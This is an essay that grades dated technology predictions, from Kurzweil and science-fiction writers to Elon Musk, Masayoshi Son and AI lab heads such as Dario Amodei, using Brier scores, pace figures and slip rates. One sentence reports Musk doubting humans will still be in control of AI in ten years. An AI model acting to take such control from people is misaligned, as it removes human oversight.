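A forecaster's score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, which is one success in two. A grader who treats the passage as a single prediction would record a failure. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. For 2019, Kurzweil predicted phone calls with three-dimensional images, fully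 convincing artificial touch and several other uses of virtual reality, so one mistaken belief produced many failed predictions. The statement with the best average rating for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue, which few people in 1999 would have doubted.

It is unclear whether even 30% is a bad score, because nobody has worked out what score to expect by chance. Armstrong thinks it is far above chance, since most specific statements about the future are false, and he calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agree with, waiting ten years, and comparing their record with his. This would at least remove credit for predictions that anybody could have made.

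Kurzweil isn't unusual in grading his own forecasts generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist rates 88% of his own group's forecasts from the 1990s as correct or essentially correct, and calls Kurzweil's self-assessment essentially sound.

### Science fiction writers and futurists

A collection of famous forecasters will usually include people who became famous for being right. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this bias by choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are known mainly for their fiction. He writes on his blog Cold Takes that they thought seriously about future technology and made predictions somewhat like today's predictions about AI. The consultancy Arb Research graded the predictions in their nonfiction for him.

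Some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964, for example, Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concluded that overall the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky read this as a sign that futurists' record is fine, though he had no clear benchmark for "fine".

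Luu disagreed. He graded predictions by the well-known futurists on Wikipedia's list and found that everyone he could score had done badly. Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% of his predictions correct, while the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Luu says these futurists tend to apply one big idea, such as Moore's law, to subjects they barely understand, and rarely examine their own mistakes.

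Because everyone on the list had failed, Luu added some people he remembered as accurate. One was the software engineer Steve Yegge, who made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Grading the predictions as written, Luu gives Yegge 4.5 out of nine, or 50%. With credit for getting the general direction right, the score rises to seven or eight, so changing the marking rule can raise it from 50% to almost 90%. Yegge's shorter deadlines may also have helped him, although Luu says the futurists did much worse than 50% even on their near-term predictions.

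The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record in Luu's review, with 23 wins from 23 bets. He mostly bets against other people's unrealistic claims, which makes a high score much easier. This takes good judgement about which claims to bet against, but it would seldom identify a big change before that change was already likely.

Luu also looked at technology executives, and found the internal memos of Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders from the 1990s uncannily accurate about the internet. He credits their detailed technical knowledge. The memos contain few dates, so he couldn't score them like the futurists' books. Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates as chief executive, had similar access to information but said there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share, so being an insider evidently isn't enough. Because Luu chose the accurate people from memory, his comparison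 can't show how often technical knowledge leads to accurate forecasts.

Pessimists did no better in Luu's informal check. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He later changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s".

### Forecasts that AI overtook

Some recent forecasts about AI have erred in the opposite direction from Kurzweil's, by underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on earlier questions) to predict AI's progress. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. On this question the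 experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. The institute has since found that its median expert also underestimated progress on more recent benchmarks.

Epoch AI graded a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that respondents had expected slightly too much progress on benchmarks. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted more benchmark progress than the others. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence, who answered a similar survey in December 2024, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

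These results don't necessarily conflict. The Olympiad forecasts looked three years ahead, while the 2025 forecasts looked one year ahead and came from people who had just watched AI beat many expectations. But the results together rule out a simple correction such as "experts are always too slow". Benchmark errors are also weak evidence about a forecaster's date for AGI. Epoch AI points out that someone may expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, not because they expect low scores.

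Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is often given as an example of someone who got AI right. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got almost everything right, with some exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted, and the United States restricted chip exports to China more than a year earlier than he had predicted. The rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, worked with Kokotajlo on the scenario it announced, so an independent grading would be stronger evidence.

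### Measuring the pace of a scenario

That scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. It describes AI's development month by month, with numbers for benchmarks, revenue and other measures, and has AI outperforming the best human programmers by March 2027. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo, his co-author Eli Lifland and their colleagues put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace for 2025, and later at about 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast, unlike the Olympiad forecasts.

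In its simplest form, a pace figure is

pace = progress made ÷ progress the scenario predicted for the same period

Suppose a benchmark score rises from 40 to 80 in a year in a scenario, but the actual score rises only to 66. The actual pace is 26 ÷ 40, or 65%, of the scenario's pace. Averaging the percentages for all the measures gives an overall figure.

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the grader also has to choose whether to measure the absolute gain or the number of doublings. If a scenario has a model's time horizon doubling every four months, from one hour to eight in a year, and the horizon reaches only four hours in that year, then the model has made 3/7 of the predicted gain, or 43%, but two of the three predicted doublings, or 67%. Counting doublings is equivalent to measuring how far through the scenario the world has got, because the model took twelve months to reach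 the scenario's eight-month level.

An average can also hide large differences. AI companies' revenue and valuations together came out at 80% of the predicted pace, but one of the graders commented on Second Thoughts that revenue alone was already ahead of the scenario when the grading was done and had since moved further ahead. The figure for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI developers' work, was only 17%.

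Much of that shortfall came from a wrong starting point. The AI Futures Project said it had overestimated uplift for early 2025 because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Suppose a scenario assumes that AI makes developers 10% faster in January and predicts 30% by December, but the true figures are zero in January and 12% in December. Measured from the assumed start, uplift has grown by 2 of the predicted 20 points, or 10% of the predicted pace. Measured from the true start, it has grown by 12 points, or 60% of the predicted pace. The December forecast is equally wrong in both cases, but progress seems to have almost stopped only when it is measured from the assumed start.

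A pace figure can be converted into a date. The stretch of the scenario from April 2025 to March 2027 lasts 23 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 35 months and end in March 2028. At 75%, it would end in autumn 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, which may not hold. The scenario's later acceleration depends on AI speeding up AI research, so a continuing shortfall in uplift would delay the later stages by more than these dates suggest.

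Similar forecasting records can sound much milder when described as "months behind" than as "65% of the pace". *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, calls the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 substantially vindicated and puts reality about one month behind. Being one month behind after the first six months is a pace of 83%. A pace of 65% over the nine months from April to December would leave reality about three months behind.

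The AI 2027 scenario did not exactly match its writers' own forecasts. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. His forecast should be graded on that date, while the pace figure applies to the scenario.

### A base rate for executives

These gradings give a starting estimate of how often a bold prediction about technology comes true. Kurzweil's outside graders put his rate between 7% and 42%, and the other scorable futurists on Luu's list were near the bottom of that range. The estimate should exclude self-assessments, and it should also exclude Caplan's bets because he wasn't the one making bold claims.

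The remaining figures can't be soundly averaged into a single error rate. Kurzweil's volunteers gave credit for mostly true statements, whereas Luu was much stricter. Most of the futurists wrote about the distant future and about industries they didn't work in. Executives often predict what their own companies will do within a few years, which should be easier, though they also have more to gain from predicting an early date.

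The choice of base rate affects who passes. The table shows the average Brier scores (lower is better) of two simple baselines, one that assigns every bold prediction a 10% chance and one that assigns 40%.

| Share of predictions that come true | 10% baseline | 40% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.33 | 0.24 |

If 40% of an executive's predictions come true and their average score is 0.28, they did better than the 10% baseline but worse than the 40% baseline. They also did worse than if they had given every prediction a 50% chance, which would have scored 0.25.

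## How have the dated predictions of Elon Musk and Masayoshi Son fared?

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which also develops AI models. He has predicted self-driving cars since 2013, usually within a year or two, so most of those deadlines have passed. His AI predictions are newer and mostly still open. Masayoshi Son's predictions about machine intelligence are all open, but he also made one about computer chips that anyone can check.

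### Self-driving cars

The table lists at least one prediction for each year, starting in 2015. "Level five" means a car that can drive itself anywhere and in all conditions. FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which most owners still have to supervise.

| Said | Musk's words | Deadline | Outcome by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Missed |
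| June 2016 | "less than two years away from complete autonomy" | June 2018 | Missed |
| April 2017 | California to New York, "no controls touched at any point" | December 2017 | Missed |
| March 2018 | "all modes of driving by the end of next year" | December 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | December 2020 | Missed |
| July 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | December 2020 | Missed |
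| January 2021 | "reliability in excess of a human this year" | December 2021 | Missed |
| April 2022 | On a par with human drivers: "I think we will achieve that this year" | December 2022 | Missed |
| July 2023 | "better than human by the end of this year" | December 2023 | Missed |
| October 2024 | "fully autonomous, unsupervised FSD in Texas and California next year" | December 2025 | Missed (Texas followed in January 2026) |
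| January 2025 | "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" | June 2025 | Partly true: on time, but with a safety monitor in the car |
| April 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously in the second half of next year" | December 2026 | Open |
| January 2026 | "in dozens of major cities by the end of the year" | December 2026 | Open |

Most of the missed predictions are easy to judge, because Tesla had no car on the road that could drive without a supervising driver. The "better than human" prediction is harder to check, but in January 2026, two years after its deadline, the car news site Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about once every 55,000 miles. American drivers crash about once every 200,000 miles, counting unreported crashes.

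Musk rarely gave a probability, though it hardly matters here. All nine predictions from December 2015 to July 2023 failed. If he meant 80% each time, his average Brier score is 0.64, against 0.01 for a baseline that gives every bold prediction a 10% chance. To match the baseline he would have to have meant 10%, and nobody says "for sure" about that. (These aren't nine independent errors, since he probably made most of them by underestimating the same problem.)

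Musk has sometimes acknowledged his missed predictions. In July 2023, he said he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. Investors who sued Tesla over such predictions lost in September 2024, when a judge accepted the company's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism.

### What Tesla runs today

In January 2026 Tesla began removing the safety monitors from some of its robotaxis in Austin. By November it ran a service with no supervisor in the car in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. It still uses safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

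The fleet is growing quickly. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) counted 1,507 Teslas registered for driverless use in Texas on 17 November, about half of them Cybercabs, which have two seats and no steering wheel. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* counted 1,556 eight days later. A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, as Teslarati points out, and the Texas register leaves out cars in Florida. Almost six years after Musk's deadline, even twice the later count would be only 0.3% of the million robotaxis he predicted for 2020.

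On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered ten million autonomous miles. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether this includes supervised miles, and that Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo has driven over 200 million. Musk had declared victory over Waymo in October, after Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week. Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

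With four weeks of 2026 left, the open predictions for the year look likely to fail. Eight metropolitan areas fall well short of "dozens of major cities", and Tesla could reach "millions" only by letting customers' existing cars drive unsupervised almost immediately. In July 2025 Musk also said "confidently" that owners would be able to add their own cars to the robotaxi fleet in 2026, but Tesla now says 2027. He forecast that same month that some owners would have unsupervised driving for personal use by the end of 2025. That may come true a year late, as Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab and aims to deliver the first ones this December.

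### Predictions that came true

Of 37 dated statements that Musk made about self-driving Teslas between September 2013 and January 2026 (there may be others), 28 failed, three are open and six came true at least in part. The Austin launch in the table is one of the six. The others are:

- In October 2014 he said that Teslas would handle most driving the next year, "for sure" on highways. Tesla released its Autopilot software for highways in October 2015.
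- In August 2022 he hoped to have self-driving "in wide release" in the United States by the end of the year. That November Tesla opened a test version to every North American customer who had paid for it, though they had to supervise it.
- In October 2024 he expected to be making Cybercabs in 2026, and in January 2026 he named April. Production began in April, very slowly. (These are two of the six.)
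- In June 2025 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's house on 28 June. A Model Y made the trip, of about 15 miles, on schedule.

These predictions are all about when Tesla would start to make, release or demonstrate something. A company has a lot of control over such dates, and it can meet a deadline by releasing a weaker product, as Tesla did in Austin. Musk has done far worse at predicting when software would reach a given level of ability, and his AI predictions are of this kind.

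### Smarter than any one human

In July 2020 Musk told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. That deadline passed in July 2025, and his later statements show that he didn't think AI had reached that level. He has also been more cautious, once expecting AGI by 2029, according to sia.ru's *Маск*. In June 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged a claim about AGI that he had made in a tweet to Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey. His later statements are about AI that surpasses any single person, or everybody together.

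| Said | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | December 2025 | Missed |
| 8 April 2024 | AI's "sentient compute" "will probably exceed all humans in 5 years" | April 2029 | Open |
| 22 January 2026 | Smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | December 2026 or 2027 | Open |
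| 22 January 2026 | "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031 | December 2031 | Open |
| June 2026 | AI surpasses the sum of human intelligence within four or five years | June 2031 | Open |
| July 2026 | The same in roughly five years, with AI better at practically everything | July 2031 | Open |
| 31 August 2026 | "anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year" | December 2027 | Open |

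Only the first deadline in the table has passed, and Musk's own later remarks show that the prediction failed, however "smarter" is defined. PPC Land's *Musk predicts AI will surpass all humanity by 2030 in Davos talk* (2026) reports that on 22 January 2026, three weeks after the deadline, he told the World Economic Forum that AI would become smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026.

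The July prediction comes from an interview with The Economist. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum user's summary, adds that Musk doubts humans will still be in control in ten years. That forecast is also still open, though a grader would have to decide what "in control" means.

The next table gives the slip rates, that is, how far each predicted date moved divided by the time between the two statements.

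| Event | First statement | Later statement | Date moved by | Time between | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full self-driving | December 2015, for December 2017 | July 2023, for December 2023 | 6.0 years | 7.6 years | 0.8 |
| AI smarter than any one human | 8 April 2024, for 31 December 2025 | 22 January 2026, for 31 December 2026 | 365 days | 654 days | 0.56 |
| The same, by the latest date Musk gave at Davos | 8 April 2024, for 31 December 2025 | 22 January 2026, for 31 December 2027 | 730 days | 654 days | 1.12 |
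| AI ahead of all humanity | 8 April 2024, for April 2029 | 22 January 2026, for January 2031 | 654 days | 654 days | 1.00 |

Musk said full self-driving was two years away in 2015 and about half a year away in 2023, so its slip rate (years of delay per year elapsed) is a little below 1. For AI smarter than any one human, the slip rate depends on whether one uses his main estimate or his outside date. Since 2024, he has continued to predict that AI will surpass all of humanity in about five years.

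A forecaster can honestly keep predicting that something is the same number of years away, but only if they also allow that it could take much longer. Musk's range at Davos, "2030 or 2031", did not allow for that.

The slip rate of 1.00 also depends on Musk having meant the same event each time. In 2024 he meant computing power, and he based his prediction on the claim that AI computing capacity was growing tenfold at least every nine months. Growth at that rate would have multiplied the world's AI hardware by about 1,500 from April 2024 to the end of August 2026, and chip makers sold far less than that would have required. By 2026 he was talking about intelligence, for which there is no way to calculate a total.

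### The same prediction with a new date?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, thinks Musk keeps making the same prediction. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compares Musk's post of 31 August with his April 2024 statement and concludes that Musk essentially just pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. If so, the predicted date moved back 730 days in the 875 days between the two statements, a slip rate of 0.83.

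The two predictions describe slightly different events, though. To be "smarter than any one human", an AI system has to beat each person by some overall standard. To do "anything digital" at a superhuman level, it has to beat the best person at every digital task. A system could be smarter overall than anyone alive and still be worse than a good bookkeeper at sorting out messy accounts. The August post leaves out physical work, but the 2024 statement didn't clearly include it. The newer prediction is therefore harder to fulfil, so its later date doesn't mean the earlier prediction was pushed back.

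The Davos statement would have given Marcus a stronger case, because it repeats the 2024 wording almost exactly but gives a date one year later. In September, Jin (2026) reported in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* that Musk expected AI to surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Both dates are a year later than the ones he gave at Davos eight months earlier, although "all fields" is again a stricter test than "any individual human".

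Musk has moved his dates earlier as well as later. He went from predicting AGI by 2029 to predicting AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, which is up to four years earlier and, if anything, a higher standard. Marcus describes a habit of quiet postponement, which fits Musk's self-driving predictions well but his AI predictions less well.

Press reports have made the August post look more specific than it is. Free Press Journal's *AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by 2027 end* lists coding, legal work, accounting and other fields that Musk supposedly named, but the list comes from a summary circulating on X. The post that Marcus reproduces doesn't mention any fields, so a grader shouldn't judge Musk's prediction by that list.

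Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars in both 2024 and 2026, and that Musk never replied. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus writes that an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered in 2024 to raise the stake to ten million. One can't infer much from Musk's silence, since even ten million dollars is a small sum to him.

By the rules applied to Musk, Marcus was right about the end of 2025. This was a fairly easy prediction, because people who doubt bold claims with short deadlines are usually right. He now doubts the 2027 prediction as well, and says AI has solved approximately none of the ten challenges he set in late 2024 for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Someone else should grade those challenges, for the same reason that Kurzweil shouldn't grade his own predictions.

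### "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived"

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. He didn't name a model or give any evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

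If he is right, his Davos prediction came true more than five weeks early. But a forecaster can't be the judge of his own forecast, and the evidence is hard to assess. Giella (2026) wrote on 23 November, in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, that nobody had checked the work. Four days later VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) called the proof machine-verified. Superintelligence is supposed to cover nearly all fields, and even a correct proof would show superhuman ability in only one, with Alpöge guiding the model.

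Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk by asking how there could be superintelligence without level-five self-driving, the subject of Musk's oldest prediction. He said most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes people who disagreed with LeCun. One said that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying customers. LeCun's objection is a good one if superintelligence has to include physical skills, but it doesn't count for much against the August prediction, which leaves them out.

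The Davos prediction will probably still be undecided on 31 December, because the outcome depends on what counts as smarter than any individual human. Under the weakest reasonable reading, an AI system qualifies if it solves a problem no mathematician could solve and the proof holds. The strictest reading requires the system to be better at everything, which today's systems are not.

In November, Musk agreed with a claim in a leaked investor letter that AI and robots would far surpass people at everything, but he added that exact timing was hugely important for investment decisions, sia.ru reported.

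### Son's chip and Son's superintelligence

Son's 2010 forecast is much easier to grade. He expected a single chip to contain more than 30 billion transistors in 2018. Graphcore's AI processor of that year had 23.6 billion, and Nvidia's largest graphics processor had 21.1 billion. Nvidia passed 30 billion in May 2020 with the A100, which has 54.2 billion. For graphics processors, Son was about 17 months late, or 17% of the eight and a half years his forecast covered, which is a good result for a forecast that long.

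A generous grader could even count Son's prediction as correct, because the largest flash memory chips on sale in 2018 stored data in more than 170 billion cells, each of which is a transistor. Son was comparing chips with brains, so processors seem the fairer choice, but either reading can be checked by counting transistors.

Son's forecast of three quadrillion transistors on a chip in 2040 can also be graded, and it looks too optimistic. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon. The transistor count of the company's largest processor has doubled roughly every two years since 2017, and at that pace it would reach three quadrillion in the early 2050s. Chips the size of a whole silicon wafer already have trillions of transistors and could get there sooner, so a grader should decide now whether they count.

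Son's forecasts for 10,000-fold intelligence have moved in the opposite direction from most of Musk's.

| Said | Claim | Predicted date | Slip rate since the previous statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Computers with an IQ of 10,000 | 2047 | |
| October 2023 | Superintelligence that surpasses human intelligence 10,000 times | 2043 | −0.5 |
| Mid-2024 | The same | 2034 | −14 |
| June 2026 | The same | 2028 | −3 |

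The slip rate of −14 means little because the two statements were only eight months apart. Over the full 9.3 years, Son's predicted date moved 18.7 years earlier, a slip rate of −2. Bringing a date forward can be sensible, and AI did progress faster than many forecasters expected. But Son's later prediction was also for something bigger, since an IQ of 10,000 is at most 100 times the average, and he hasn't explained what evidence led him to cut 15 years from his estimate between 2023 and 2026.

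None of these deadlines has passed, so Son has no misses on superintelligence yet. Even after they pass, graders may be unable to prove that he missed one. Anybody could look up how many transistors a chip had in 2018, but if Son announces in 2028 that superintelligence has arrived, as Musk did in 2026, nobody will be able to measure whether it is 10,000 or 50 times smarter than a person.

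## How have the predictions of the heads of AI laboratories fared?

The heads of the leading AI laboratories usually predict what their own models will do within a few years, so several of their deadlines have already passed. The table covers well-known predictions by Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) with deadlines up to the end of 2026. The list is incomplete, so the share of predictions in it that came true is not a reliable measure of how often these leaders are right.

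| Speaker | Words | Deadline | What would count | Outcome by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | "basically like a generally well educated human", which "could happen in two or three years" | August 2026 | A model holds its own in an hour's conversation | Mostly true |
| Altman, January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | December 2025 | Agents "materially change the output of companies" | Partly true |
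| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | "Probably in 2025", an AI that is "a sort of midlevel engineer" | December 2025 | AI does a mid-level engineer's job | Missed |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | "hopefully" AI-designed drugs in trials "by the end of the year" | December 2025 | A trial of a drug from his company Isomorphic Labs | Missed (more a goal than a forecast) |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI safety level 3: "We may actually hit that this year" | December 2025 | Anthropic applies the level to a model | True, by Anthropic's own judgement |
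| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | See below | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months AI "may" write "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | See below | Not met, but he said only "may" |
| Altman, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | December 2026 | Experts accept a new result from an AI system | True |
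| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 | September 2026 | See below | OpenAI says it met the goal |

### 90% of the code

Amodei made his prediction about code on 10 March 2025, when asked about AI's effect on jobs. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025), so the deadline was 10 September at the latest. He added that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, settle its overall design and judge whether it was secure.

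He didn't explain which code he meant. Fortune (2025) took it to be "all the code produced". On that reading he was far off. When six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies actually put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better sources point the same way. Fortune (2026) gave figures of about 30% for Microsoft and, from a study in *Science*, 29% for Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. (The study's data end before Amodei spoke, so they show the starting point more than the result.)

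A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research adopts this reading in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and still finds that he missed. Seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers added to the shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The estimate relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it.

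Amodei disagreed, though not consistently. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a wide range, since people write three times as much of the code at 70% as at 90%. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East used the stronger claim as its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. In the same month Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code unit, said that Claude wrote "most code" and declined to give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025).

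Anthropic first published a defined number in 2026. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A footnote explains that the company's leaders had been saying 90% or more because they were including scripts and experimental code that nobody merges. It also calls the 80% conservative, because the company can't trace all of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. If such tools wrote one in nine merged lines, Claude's 80% of all lines would be 90% of the lines that either Claude or a person wrote.

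Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Both figures are self-reported, and each company chose what to count.

One could also count merged changes instead of lines. Cherny wrote in January 2026 that he had submitted 27 changes one day and 22 the next, all written entirely by Claude, and that the figure for the company was "pretty much 100%". An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company's figure was 70% to 90%. The choice of unit can change the percentage a lot. If engineers merge ten changes of 100 lines each, and AI writes half of each change, then AI has written 50% of the lines, contributed to 100% of the changes and written none of them alone.

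| Reading of "the code" | Evidence | True by 10 September 2025? | True later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Estimates of 20% to 40% | No | Unknown |
| New code at Google | 75% in April 2026 | No | Not by April 2026 |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | No | Close by May 2026 |
| Changes merged at Anthropic | All of some engineers' changes by January 2026 | No figure | Possibly |
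| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | "closer to 90% than 50%" in October 2025, according to Redwood Research | Doubtful | Probably |
| Lines merged by some teams at Anthropic | About 90% in October 2025 | Possibly | Yes |

The prediction was wrong. It holds only if one limits it to Anthropic and either counts scripts that engineers run once and throw away or leaves out most of the teams. That reading is too strained for a statement about "the code" in a discussion of jobs across the economy.

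Amodei's 90% forecast was closer than a forecast of no change would have been. In October 2025, it was about 40 points too high for Anthropic's merged lines of code, while a forecast of no change from, say, 3% would have been 47 points too low. By May 2026, Amodei's figure was within ten points and the no-change forecast was off by more than 75. He was right about the direction and eventual size of the change, but he expected it much too early.

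Redwood Research suggests treating Amodei's words as a 65% chance of success within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, against 0.01 for the 10% baseline. Redwood also says its author, who had predicted a miss, would have won a little over one "bit" from Amodei. Winning one bit means having given twice as much probability to what happened, which here would be 70% for a miss against Amodei's 35%.

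In October 2025, Redwood Research expected a reasonable version of the 90% mark to be reached 9 to 15 months after Amodei's statement, or by June 2026 at the latest. Anthropic was still reporting "more than 80%" for May 2026. Unless the untraced lines make up the difference, Redwood's forecast was a little too optimistic, like the Amodei prediction it criticized.

AI could also reach a 90% share of code without people writing any less of it. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote up to 20% of that, they were writing up to 1.6 times as much by hand as before, even with AI's share at 80% or more. The same could happen to the world's code. Anthropic cites GitHub figures of about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and a pace of 14 billion a year by mid-2026. If AI produced everything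 above the 2025 level, its share would be about 93%, and programmers could be working exactly as before.

Redwood Research guesses that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code are less than twice as productive. Amodei spoke of teams becoming roughly ten times as productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was four times as productive, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower.

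In January 2026 Amodei made a bolder prediction about the same work: AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do, from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027. In June Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, as judged by another copy of Claude. It also reported that human review had become a bottleneck, so engineers were still doing a necessary part of the job.

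### Powerful AI in two or three years

Amodei's main forecast is about what he calls powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In an October 2024 essay he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and work alone for days or weeks. He has predicted many times when it will arrive.

| Said | Forecast | Dates |
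|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "by 2026 or 2027", if the trend continues | End of 2026 to end of 2027 |
| 6 March 2025 (Anthropic, to the White House) | "late 2026 or early 2027" | About January 2027 |
| 10 March 2025 | In "two years, three years, maybe four years", with 70% to 80% confidence | March 2027 to March 2029 |
| January 2026 | Possibly as little as one or two years away | January 2027 to January 2028 |
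| June 2026 | Likely if AI keeps scaling for "a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 |

The fourth forecast is from Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and the fifth from Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Both ends of Amodei's range moved six months later in the 19 months between November 2024 and June 2026, a slip rate of about 0.3. The rate depends on the starting point. Anthropic's submission to the White House and Amodei's talk at the Council on Foreign Relations were only four days apart, but the slip rate up to June 2026, measured from the middle of each range, is 0.7 from the submission and −0.2 from the talk. Metaculus would use the talk, because it accepts only a person's own statements. Either way, Amodei's dates have moved less than Musk's for self-driving.

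The prediction in Amodei's talk is also the easiest to score because he gave a probability. If "70 or 80 percent" means 75% by March 2029, the Brier score will be 0.06 if powerful AI arrives by then and 0.56 if it doesn't. Amodei acknowledged to the audience that he could be wrong and that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him.

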